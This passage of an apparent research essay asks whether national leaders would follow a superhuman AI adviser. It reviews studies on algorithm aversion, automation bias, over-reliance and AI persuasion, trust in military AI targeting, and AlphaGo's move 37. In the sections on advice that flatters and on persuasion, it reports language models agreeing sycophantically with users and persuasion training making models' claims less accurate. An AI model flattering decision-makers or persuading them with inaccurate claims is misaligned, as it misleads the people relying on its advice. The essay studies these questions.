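Logg and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave everyone the same advice and changed only the label. In the photograph experiment, the advice was 163 pounds, one pound below the true answer. People gave this advice a weight of 0.45 if they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they believed it came from other people. They also preferred the algorithm when predicting the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and even when predicting whether one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academics,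 mostly recruited through a society for the study of decision-making, to guess the result of the attraction experiment. On average, they expected people to prefer human advice.

The exception was a group of 70 national security professionals. They gave little weight to any advice, and they were less accurate than members of the public when the advice came from an algorithm.

These results conflict with the earlier ones less than the two papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues did not tell people how the algorithm had performed, and Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people without this information were often willing to use the model. People's preference for the algorithm also depended on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88% of participants preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own.

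That difference could matter inside a government. The foreign minister and the ambassador have to choose between the oracle's judgment and their own, while a prime minister with no firm opinion on fishing rights chooses between the oracle and other people, which may be easier. So the most stubborn resistance might come from the advisers, whom the oracle could replace.

People can prefer algorithms to other people and still give both too little weight. Logg and colleagues showed this in a further experiment with 671 participants. Some received the guess of one randomly chosen person and gave it a weight of 0.24. Others received the output of an algorithm, learned that it was based on the guesses of 314 people, and gave it a weight of 0.34. By the formula above, the best weight for the algorithm's output would be 314/315, or almost 1, if those guesses had independent errors and were each about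 as good as the participant's own.

This is probably the best laboratory evidence for premise 3, because it doesn't depend on people disliking machines. People seem to be attached to their own first answer, and advice from an algorithm shifts them from it only slightly more than advice from a person does.

### When each reaction appears

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), published in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to try to reconcile the two bodies of work. It proposes that people prefer AI for a decision only if they think that the AI is more capable than a human at making it and that the decision doesn't need to be tailored to the individual case.

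The data fit this fairly well. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations. In all other cases they preferred humans, by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. A gap of 0.50 means that about 69% of the ratings people gave to humans would be above the average rating they gave to AI.

The prime minister's case probably belongs in the second group. Even someone who accepts that the oracle is the better strategist may feel that this dispute with this neighbour is unlike any other. With eight extreme results removed, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports a preference for humans of 0.43 in situations of this type, where people see the AI as more capable but want individual treatment. But an oracle that plainly knows the neighbour's politics in more detail than the ambassador does might satisfy the wish for individual treatment.

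Even under favourable conditions, people may prefer humans. In the same analysis, the effect for capable AI on standard tasks should fall, in 80% of new settings, between a slight preference for humans (0.14) and a clear preference for AI (0.67). The most recent studies it covers date from 2022, when hardly anyone had used a capable chatbot. More people would presumably now judge AI to be better at more tasks.

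The 2025 analysis found a stronger preference for AI when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis with a similar result. People who only judged the advice rated AI and human advice about equally, while people who had to decide whether to follow it preferred human advice. The gap narrowed when the decision had little to do with them personally, but that would not apply to a prime minister whose career is at stake.

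Some researchers doubt that people have a general aversion to algorithms. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) report three experiments in which 841 people made decisions about money and romance by choosing between algorithms and humans that offered different amounts of control and different benefits. They found little sign that people reject algorithms by default. Participants traded control against results, and weighed the two differently in each setting. On this view, a leader who rejects the oracle's advice may do so because they place a high value on staying in charge.

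### Letting people change the answer

If people want control over an algorithm's forecasts, a little might be enough to get them to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. They could use a model's forecasts, and everyone learned that these were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% used them, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

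A second study, with 816 people, tested how much freedom to adjust a model's forecasts people needed before they would choose to use it. When they could not adjust the forecasts, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68%. A change of 2 percentiles can correct little of a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, but allowing it raised use of the model almost as much as allowing a change of 10. People who could adjust the model were more accurate because more of them used it.

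The effect also lasted after people had seen the model's mistakes, at least for one more round. In a third study, participants made ten forecasts, learned how far off they had been and then chose a method for the next ten. More than 80% in every group still used the model in some way. Those who chose to adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, against 20.3 for those who chose to adjust them freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. People picked their own method, so these groups may have differed in other ways.

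In a further experiment, letting people make small changes made them more willing to accept forecasts from both humans and algorithms. The share who accepted another person's forecasts rose from 21% to 41%, and the share who accepted an algorithm's rose from 46% to 69%.

A percentile can change by two points without much harm, but an oracle's plan may depend on the detail that a minister wants to change. The prime minister could still choose the wording and day of the announcement. It is an open question whether such choices would satisfy anyone who knew that they did not affect the plan.

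Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found an average improvement of 0.23 standard deviations, which is small. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55 standard deviations. The approaches they consider most promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective. Both suit a film recommendation or a sales forecast better than a secret negotiation, because a secret negotiation has no previous users to cite and other ministers will insist that the question is political.

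### From students to prime ministers

Nearly all of these participants were students or people paid to do small online tasks. They were typically offered a few dollars for accuracy, or a ticket in a raffle for ten dollars. Higher stakes might make people look harder for the best source of advice, or cling to their own judgment. Bailey and colleagues found that paying for accuracy had no separate effect on how much weight people gave to advice, but the sums were so small that this is little evidence of how people would weigh advice in a war.

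A leader who has won elections by trusting their own instincts also has more reason than a student to keep doing so, and the evidence from national security professionals weakly supports this. But leaders are also more used to relying on advice than a student guessing a stranger's weight. A prime minister acts every day on briefings about tax law or air defence that no single person could check.

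The experiments also made mistakes unusually easy to see. Participants learned the right answer seconds after the forecast, while a government may argue for years about whether a concession worked. If nobody can be sure that an oracle has erred, it might escape the reaction that Dietvorst and colleagues found. But its opponents in the cabinet could also call every disappointing result an error.

The biggest difference between these studies and the case of superhuman AI is the quality of the advice, because none of the algorithms tested was superhuman. The best models made errors about half as large as those of untrained people, and the algorithm in the photograph experiment was just an average of earlier guesses. Dietvorst and colleagues accepted in 2015 that people would forgive an algorithm's mistakes if its advantage over people were large enough, but they did not know how large it had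 to be. They wrote that this question "may not be an urgent one to answer", because algorithms in practice rarely outperformed people by much more than theirs did.

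## Over-reliance and persuasion

In most of the advice-taking experiments, people gave good advice too little weight. Researchers who study pilots and doctors have long worried about the opposite mistake, doing whatever the machine recommends. If leaders behave like that with an oracle, premise 3 is false. Even if a leader is reluctant at first, a superhuman adviser might be able to persuade them.

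Automation bias means following a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper about algorithms in hiring, quotes an older definition, the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias can lead people to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, which is called an error of omission. The government would make this error if the neighbour was moving warships and nobody looked because the oracle never mentioned it. People can also make an error of commission, which is doing the wrong thing because the machine recommended it, such as the prime minister giving up the fishing rights on the oracle's bad advice.

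Premise 3 concerns only the oracle's recommendations. A prime minister who rejects every bold proposal may still assume that all is well when the oracle gives no warning.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured how often 120 medical students missed prescribing mistakes and accepted false alarms while prescribing drugs for nine simulated patients. Correct computer alerts reduced the number of mistakes they missed by 38% to 47%, depending on the difficulty of the task. Incorrect computer support increased that number by 25% to 33%. The students accepted false alarms more than half the time.

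### Why accuracy makes people less careful

More reliable machines tend to cause more automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 finding by Lyell and Coiera that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more of a machine's failures when it was less reliable, though they still caught fewer than people doing the task by hand.

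A simple model explains why. Suppose that the machine errs with probability *p*, that checking its output costs *k* and catches an error with probability *d*, and that an uncaught error costs *L*. Checking is then worthwhile only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *k*.

As the machine improves, *p* falls, and eventually it makes sense to stop checking. After that, every error gets through.

People may be better off with a more accurate machine even if they stop checking it. If a machine errs in 10% of cases and people catch 60% of its errors, 4% of the results are wrong. If a better machine errs in 1% of cases and nobody checks it, only 1% are wrong. An experiment limited to cases where the machine fails would find much more automation bias with the better machine, even though fewer of the overall results are wrong.

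In a decision about war, *L* is so large that checking the advice would be worthwhile even if the oracle were rarely wrong. But if nobody can verify the advice, *d* is close to zero, and checking achieves little however large *L* is.

### Following random and wrong advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people would follow a robot when lives seemed to depend on it. Participants saw eight greyscale pictures of places, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard the robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times and never learned whether they had been right. The robot said at the start that it could make mistakes,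 but it actually agreed or disagreed at random.

In the first experiment, 135 participants reversed their identification in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54%. In the second, 423 online participants reversed theirs in 67% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. Participants changed their decisions about whether to fire about as often.

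These results seem to contradict the finding that people move only 39% of the way towards advice, but both can be true. Suppose a participant is 55% sure that a picture showed enemies, and takes the robot's disagreement to mean that the chance is only 25%. With a weight of 0.39, the participant's new estimate is

0.55 + 0.39 × (0.25 − 0.55) = 0.43,

which is enough to reverse the decision. Someone who started at 80% would end at 59% and stick with their first answer. Holbrook and colleagues found this pattern. In the first experiment, people who resisted the robot had begun with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, against 49 for those who gave way.

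The experiment mainly shows that people who are unsure defer easily, though it also shows that they readily assume a machine is competent. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, without any evidence. They were wrong about this robot, but would be right about a superhuman oracle. Participants also got no feedback, which resembles high politics. But the foreign minister and the ambassador have spent years on the dispute, and are much surer of their opinions than someone trying to remember a picture they saw briefly.

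More recent experiments gave people the option of not answering. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They picked questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice would not be a sensible way to save effort. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. A replication found 44% and 3%.

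Across the later experiments, when no money was at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it only 9.2%. Since people with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, some of them must have replaced correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. In the experiment that measured confidence, people averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

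Financial incentives reduced over-reliance somewhat in one experiment. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They consulted the AI less often, and the share of questions they declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%, but people who faced the same payments without the AI declined 41%. By these figures, people with the AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and people without it about 3 cents.

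A government's equivalent of "I don't know" is to postpone a decision or choose a course that is tolerable whatever the other side does. Advisers who admit that they cannot predict the other side's reaction may recommend one of these options. A confident answer from an AI could make the same people feel that they know enough to commit. But participants had little reason to care about the colour of a turtle, and the amounts of money were tiny. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not test whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much, which is the case that matters for superhuman advice.

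### Warnings and other safeguards

The most common safeguard, a notice that the AI can make mistakes, does not seem to do much. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on whether people notice an AI's errors and reports that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of them, medical students who saw the standard warning about ChatGPT took its diagnostic advice about as often as those who saw no warning.

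Citing sources worked better, probably because it makes answers easier to check. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail also helped them catch its errors in three fields. Explanations alone could make things worse, because they increased reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. The four pages on the prime minister's desk might have the same effect.

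The better safeguards would be hard to apply to an oracle. Its owners may be unable to confirm its sources on a foreign party's feuds, and they would need a long record of its failures to learn where it goes wrong.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Neither looks like a strong protection by itself. Their participants had already committed to an answer when the robot spoke. In the film experiments, people hardly ever declined to answer, whether they had to ask for the AI's advice or it appeared automatically.

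### Talking a leader round

Over-reliance research mostly uses machines that give short answers. Conversational AI can also argue, and several large experiments have measured how persuasive it is. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it how to argue increased its persuasiveness by up to 27%. Both effects were larger than those of personalizing the arguments or using a larger model.

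*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI changed people's attitudes more than elite competitive debaters did. The researchers then had AI compete with a professional canvassing firm to get people to donate real money to charity, and concluded that AI was also better at changing behaviour.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compared open and covert persuasion by AI. In a survey experiment with 1,406 people, one open conversation with an AI shifted opinions on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. The researchers estimate that this would change the vote on a basic income proposal by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect, equivalent to one percentage point, which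 could easily be chance. An oracle's advice is more like the open conversation, because the prime minister has asked for it and knows that the oracle is making a case.

A shift of 21 points would decide almost any referendum, but a leader's decision differs from a survey answer, most importantly because changing what people think may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI persuaded participants to sign real petitions and give money. However, there was no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. Providing information explained the effect on attitudes but apparently not on actions. The prime minister might therefore accept everything the oracle claims about the neighbour's factions and still not sign the order.

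Someone whose opinion starts one standard deviation short of agreement would need nearly three times the average shift to agree. Survey participants also talk to the AI alone and don't have to defend their opinions afterwards, whereas a prime minister has to defend theirs to the foreign minister, who can argue back and may have an AI to help.

On the other hand, these effects came from single conversations, often with models that are no longer the best. A superhuman adviser could make its case every day for a month to one person it knows well. It could probably win over a prime minister who was already wavering, but the surveys are much weaker evidence that it could win over one whose whole cabinet calls the plan a blunder.

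### Advice that flatters

*How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a TIME report that Donald Trump spent hours in December 2025 questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company. Trump, who was then ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats, asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. The operation to capture Maduro took place the next month, and celebrations followed. Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

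The officials' account in Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026) shows Trump consulting Grok on a matter of war without apparent reluctance, and trusting it more after one correct prediction. It does not settle whether Grok's advice led him to order the kidnapping. Trump was already attacking Venezuelan boats, so he had reason to welcome the answer. The story is therefore poor evidence of how he would have treated a recommendation to leave Maduro alone.

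The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". Language models are prone to this because they tend to be sycophantic, or too quick to agree with their users. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe a feedback loop in which a model's agreement reinforces what users already believe and discourages them from examining it critically.

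If leaders follow an AI's advice only when it matches what they would have done anyway, the advice gives them no advantage. A government could follow 95% of its AI's recommendations and be no better off, so a high rate of adherence does not by itself refute the argument that distrust erodes the advantage of having the AI.

Flattering advice can also do harm. When Holbrook and colleagues' robot agreed with people, their confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100, even though its agreement was random. A prime minister who gains confidence this way may drop a fallback plan the cabinet would otherwise have kept.

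People do not always want agreement, though. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. For someone who put family first, one adviser might recommend declining the promotion because being present for the children matters. Another might also recommend declining it, but because that leaves the person free for a bigger job later. The third might recommend accepting it because the money would help the family.

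Participants most often chose to consult the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices). For new tasks, their preferences moved towards the adviser that matched both their values and their decision. The share who wanted no adviser rose from 12% for consultation to 38% when the AI would act for them.

This gives some reason to hope that a prime minister might listen to an oracle's unwelcome advice if the oracle argued from what the prime minister already cares about. But people may want to hear a recommendation and still not follow it. Park and colleagues also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the adviser that was meant to oppose them.

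### The persuasion dilemma

If leaders' reluctance to follow an oracle's advice reduces the advantage it gives them, a more persuasive oracle could help, but it could also persuade them to follow bad advice. In the survey experiment on basic income, the AI argued against whatever each person believed, so it moved supporters and opponents in opposite directions and cannot have been right both times. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of their models' factual claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive made them less accurate.

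With the earlier payoffs, a success gains 1 unit and a failure loses 3. An oracle that is right 90% of the time then gains an average of 0.6 units per recommendation if the prime minister always follows it, and 0.3 if the prime minister refuses half its recommendations at random. An oracle that is right only 50% of the time loses 1 unit and 0.5 units respectively. Persuading the prime minister to stop refusing therefore doubles both the gain from the good oracle and the loss from the bad one. If the two oracles are equally likely, following every recommendation loses on average, as before.

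The better the oracle is at arguing, the less it helps the prime minister to accept only convincing arguments. Suppose that, after taking account of the recommendation itself, the prime minister puts the chance that the concession will succeed at 20%. A human adviser might make a convincing case for 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, so hearing one should raise the estimate to 50%. If the oracle can make a convincing case for 99% of good plans and 90% of bad ones, hearing one should raise it only to about 22%. A prime minister who reasons this way won't be persuaded by the oracle's bad advice, but will also turn down the concession when the oracle is right.

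## How officers and officials treat AI recommendations

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or online workers. The prime minister's order to give up the fishing rights would go to people with years of training in diplomacy and defence, who may treat AI recommendations differently. Several recent experiments have tested soldiers, future officers and security officials, though not heads of government.

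### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is probably the study that comes closest to a real decision about using force. They built a replica of an AI system that recommends military targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes. Some believed the intelligence came from the AI system, and others believed it came from human intelligence officers.

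*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that study participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from people than when it came from AI. The gap was largest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants saw more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias. A reader of the study, commenting under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), says the extra detail consisted of three points of source data.

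The researchers call the result algorithm aversion, but it does not show that officers rejected better advice, because the AI's intelligence was not known to be better than theirs. Refusing also meant not killing anyone. Officers might accept an AI's advice more readily if it advised against a strike, because following it would then be the cautious choice.

The effect of the extra detail is encouraging, but an officer can read three pieces of source data and judge them. The prime minister's oracle relies on thousands of small estimates. Seeing three of them might reassure the prime minister without providing much basis for that reassurance.

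### Near-automatic approval in Gaza

By contrast, six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that in the war in Gaza, they spent just seconds on each target recommended by Lavender, one of the military's AI targeting systems, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They said Israeli intelligence did this despite knowing that Lavender was only 90% accurate. The system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 according to how many characteristics of a militant they had, and its list reached 37,000 people at one point (Fortune, 2024). One officer, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*, spent 20 seconds per target and felt that a human added nothing except "a stamp of approval".

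These accounts may be wrong. The officers are anonymous, and the Israeli military says it strikes only military targets and operatives. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim about seconds per target was probably incorrect.

Even if the accounts are accurate, they do not contradict the experiments, which compared two sources of intelligence. Suppose that officers approve 96% of the strikes that human analysts propose and 90% of those that an AI proposes. A researcher would correctly find aversion to the AI, and a journalist would correctly report that officers approve almost everything it recommends. (These numbers are invented.)

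The volume of targets probably matters too. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour each, ten officers would need roughly a year. Participants in an experiment don't have that many names to review, and they know researchers are watching them.

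Officers in Gaza also worked under rules set by their commanders. Kahn and colleagues think the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. The rules on civilian deaths had apparently become looser as well. According to a former legal adviser cited by the NZ Herald, in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. The Israeli human rights organisation Breaking the Silence says it accepted about 15 for a low-level Hamas member in the Gaza war. Strikes that participants in the experiments would have considered exceptional might therefore have been routine in the war.

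The machine also helped the army do what it already wanted. One Lavender user said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. The reader on Schneier's blog reports that participants in the Israeli experiments who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

If the press reports are right, an army can get its officers to act on a machine's output on a large scale, much as a trading firm acts on price predictions. But the commanders had chosen this policy, and most of the people its mistakes would kill were on the other side. The reports are much weaker evidence that the same commanders would accept a recommendation they disliked, such as an early ceasefire.

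### Cadets identifying aircraft

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgment. Trained people sometimes override a correct machine even when hundreds of lives depend on it. One disaster can't show how often this happens, partly because nobody investigates cases where a crew rightly ignores a faulty machine and nothing goes wrong.

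Kahn and colleagues studied a similar task in a survey experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while others read that testing was still under way. Each participant did this ten times.

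The comparison group came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which had given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. The new paper used the 702 who had attended university and were no older than 25.

In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, Kahn and colleagues found that cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and members of the public did so 9.0% of the time. The advice was wrong in only about half of these rounds, so the risk of being misled when it was wrong was about twice as high as these figures. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that risk at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

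The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the rounds and the public in 45.1%. The cadets' figure is hard to believe, because 44.4% of all rounds would be almost nine-tenths of the rounds in which the advice was correct. If the figures are right, they suggest that West Point made people less gullible but no more willing to accept good advice.

The likely explanation is that the paper counts cadets as following advice only if they switched to it. The number of rounds analysed, 516, is close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right, the AI's advice matched the cadet's answer, and there was no reason to switch.

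Cadets' accuracy in the practice rounds, 77%, allows a rough correction. If they were equally accurate in the easier rounds, their first answer would have been wrong in about 59 of the roughly 258 rounds where the AI was right. They would have switched in about 29 of those 59, and so refused correct advice about half the time when their first answer was wrong. This is only an estimate, because the practice rounds had no time limit. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves, not because they distrusted the AI.

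Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), but whether it was a machine or a person made little difference. The public switched at almost the same rate for tested and less tested advisers (11.7% against 11.4%). The paper's tables show about twice as much switching overall as its text, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages. A strong record might therefore increase an oracle's influence on officers more than on the public.

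Whether training explains the difference is less clear. Horowitz and Kahn found that over-reliance on AI follows a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets had learned enough to get past this stage. However, in Kahn and colleagues' own statistical model, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, and were more often male. Some other feature of West Point, or of the people who choose to go there, may have made them less likely to over-rely on AI.

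Good experiences with an AI could also make leaders less careful. *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026) was designed to test this with 102 people who had led others for at least a year. About half first received sound AI advice on valuing a warehouse and judging a job candidate. The AI then gave everyone bad advice, recommending that the company spend another $10 million launching a product because it had already spent $90 million on it, even though forecasters expected the product to lose money. Data collection ended in September 2026, but the study's registration does not yet report results.

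### What senior officers say they trust

Officers at the US war colleges are much closer to advising a president than West Point cadets, who are decades away from it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. They read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war, and rated their trust in each. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's precision, its autonomy, the rules governing it and the number of civilians killed, so Lushenko could estimate how much each one affected trust.

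On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise, though one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Trust averaged 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation, and American regulation raised it by nearly as much. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference, so fear of falling behind a rival did not seem to make officers more trusting.

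An oracle takes no action itself, so it would avoid the penalty for full autonomy. Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which fell to 0.47 at the highest number of deaths. But officers in the survey could read how many civilians died and how much the technology contributed to the mission, whereas the prime minister has to decide whether to trust the oracle before knowing how the concession will turn out.

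Lushenko presents the results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic deliberation, but they seem more informative about trust in weapons and other equipment. An officer could trust a drone that rarely misses and still ignore an AI that recommends abandoning a province. Officers might also rely on a machine more or less than their survey answers suggest.

Expertise may make people harder to advise. A controlled study by the National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate when they worked with AI whose recommendations were easier to explain. But people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms. Logg and colleagues similarly found that a small group of national security professionals gave little weight to advice from anyone. The foreign minister and the ambassador presumably consider themselves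 experts on the neighbour, so they may be hard to advise about it.

### Giving the machine authority

Christopher Whyte, a security scholar, has tested how officials react when an AI does more than advise. Nearly 700 people working in homeland security or emergency management in the United States and three European countries took part in one simulation, about interference by a foreign government, according to Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, where he teaches. In *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, Whyte (2025) reports that participants became wary and less assertive when they saw AI tools shaping important events, but not when there was no AI or when it gave human analysts limited help.

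Whyte found much the same in two other simulations, with military and policy professionals. According to the VCU Wilder School, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when an AI had authority to make decisions. When the AI was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in an ordinary crisis.

This seems to favour oracles, because an oracle has no authority. But people who behave as they would in an ordinary crisis may simply be relying on their own judgment. An oracle can also acquire authority in practice. If the cabinet had followed its last 20 recommendations, officials might reasonably see it as running foreign policy and become as hesitant as Whyte's participants.

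Hesitation can do harm even when people eventually agree. Brookings' *Trust but verify* warns that a lack of trust can delay the approval of targets, which could affect the outcome of a war. Waiting three more weeks for intelligence would use up most of the month before the prime minister's talks.

In Whyte's simulation, participants who thought that AI could fully replace their own professional work did not show the restraint that others did, and education did less to steer them towards prudent decisions. A cabinet could therefore contain some ministers who resist the AI's advice and others who would follow almost any of it, so their average level of trust would be a poor guide to what they decided together.

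Decision-makers may also react differently when a person relays the AI's advice. In two earlier experiments, Whyte (2023, *Learning to trust Skynet*) found that technical expertise helped people judge how useful and credible AI-based information was. When they believed a human was involved, expertise helped less and they were willing to act on less information. The cabinet might accept the concession more easily if the ambassador presented it, even if the ambassador couldn't check it either.

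### None of these advisers was superhuman

None of these studies used an adviser that participants knew to be superhuman. At West Point, the advice was right about half the time on a question with two possible answers, so cadets would have lost nothing on average by ignoring it. The other studies tested how people react to a source of intelligence, a description of a technology or an AI's role in a crisis. Several measured attitudes or choices in a survey, where mistakes had no real consequences. Officials who had watched an oracle outperform them for ten years might discount its advice much less.

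If officials still discounted AI advice most when the stakes were highest, as the Israeli personnel did, they could lose much more than their overall acceptance rate suggests. Suppose an oracle gives good advice on 100 minor matters, each worth 1 unit, and three major ones, each worth 100. Officials accept 90 of the minor recommendations and one of the major ones. They have followed 91 of 103 recommendations, or 88%, but gained only 190 of the 400 units available.

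## Unexpected moves by superhuman game engines

The advisers in the experiments so far were weak or of unknown quality. Game engines, the programs that play games such as chess and Go, are known to be stronger than the best human players. By the early 2000s the best chess players could no longer beat the leading engines, and the same became true of Go in 2016. Players have had years to decide what to do with superhuman advice, and databases record millions of their moves.

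### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround more territory than their opponent. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. David Silver, who was there with DeepMind, recalls in Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that players learn from a very young age to play this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which lets the opponent keep more territory along the side, and players thought that was too much to give away.

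According to Silver, Go players were so shocked that they wondered whether AlphaGo's operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who had helped build the program, was watching in DeepMind's London office. The colleague explaining the game to the staff there was taken aback and paused. They spent the next hour or two trying to work out what AlphaGo's plan was. Google later put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, in a statement that History of Information reproduces.

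Opinion of the move changed within hours. After losing, Lee said that he had never felt ahead and that AlphaGo had played a nearly perfect game, according to the Future of Life Institute's *the human dethroning continues*. Silver says the move is now part of ordinary Go knowledge.

AlphaGo's operator did not choose where to place the stones. A professional playing Lee with AlphaGo as an adviser would probably have refused move 37, or at least asked whether the program had a bug. The move broke a rule they had followed since childhood, and AlphaGo could not explain it. Even DeepMind's staff, who had seen the program win the day before, did not know how to interpret it.

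The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how rarely humans would choose the move, not how likely the move is to be bad. It shouldn't have made the professional more reluctant, though it presumably would have.

A single refusal might not have cost much. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used an engine to judge 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. For each move they calculated

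gap = (chance of winning after the engine's move) − (chance of winning after the player's move),

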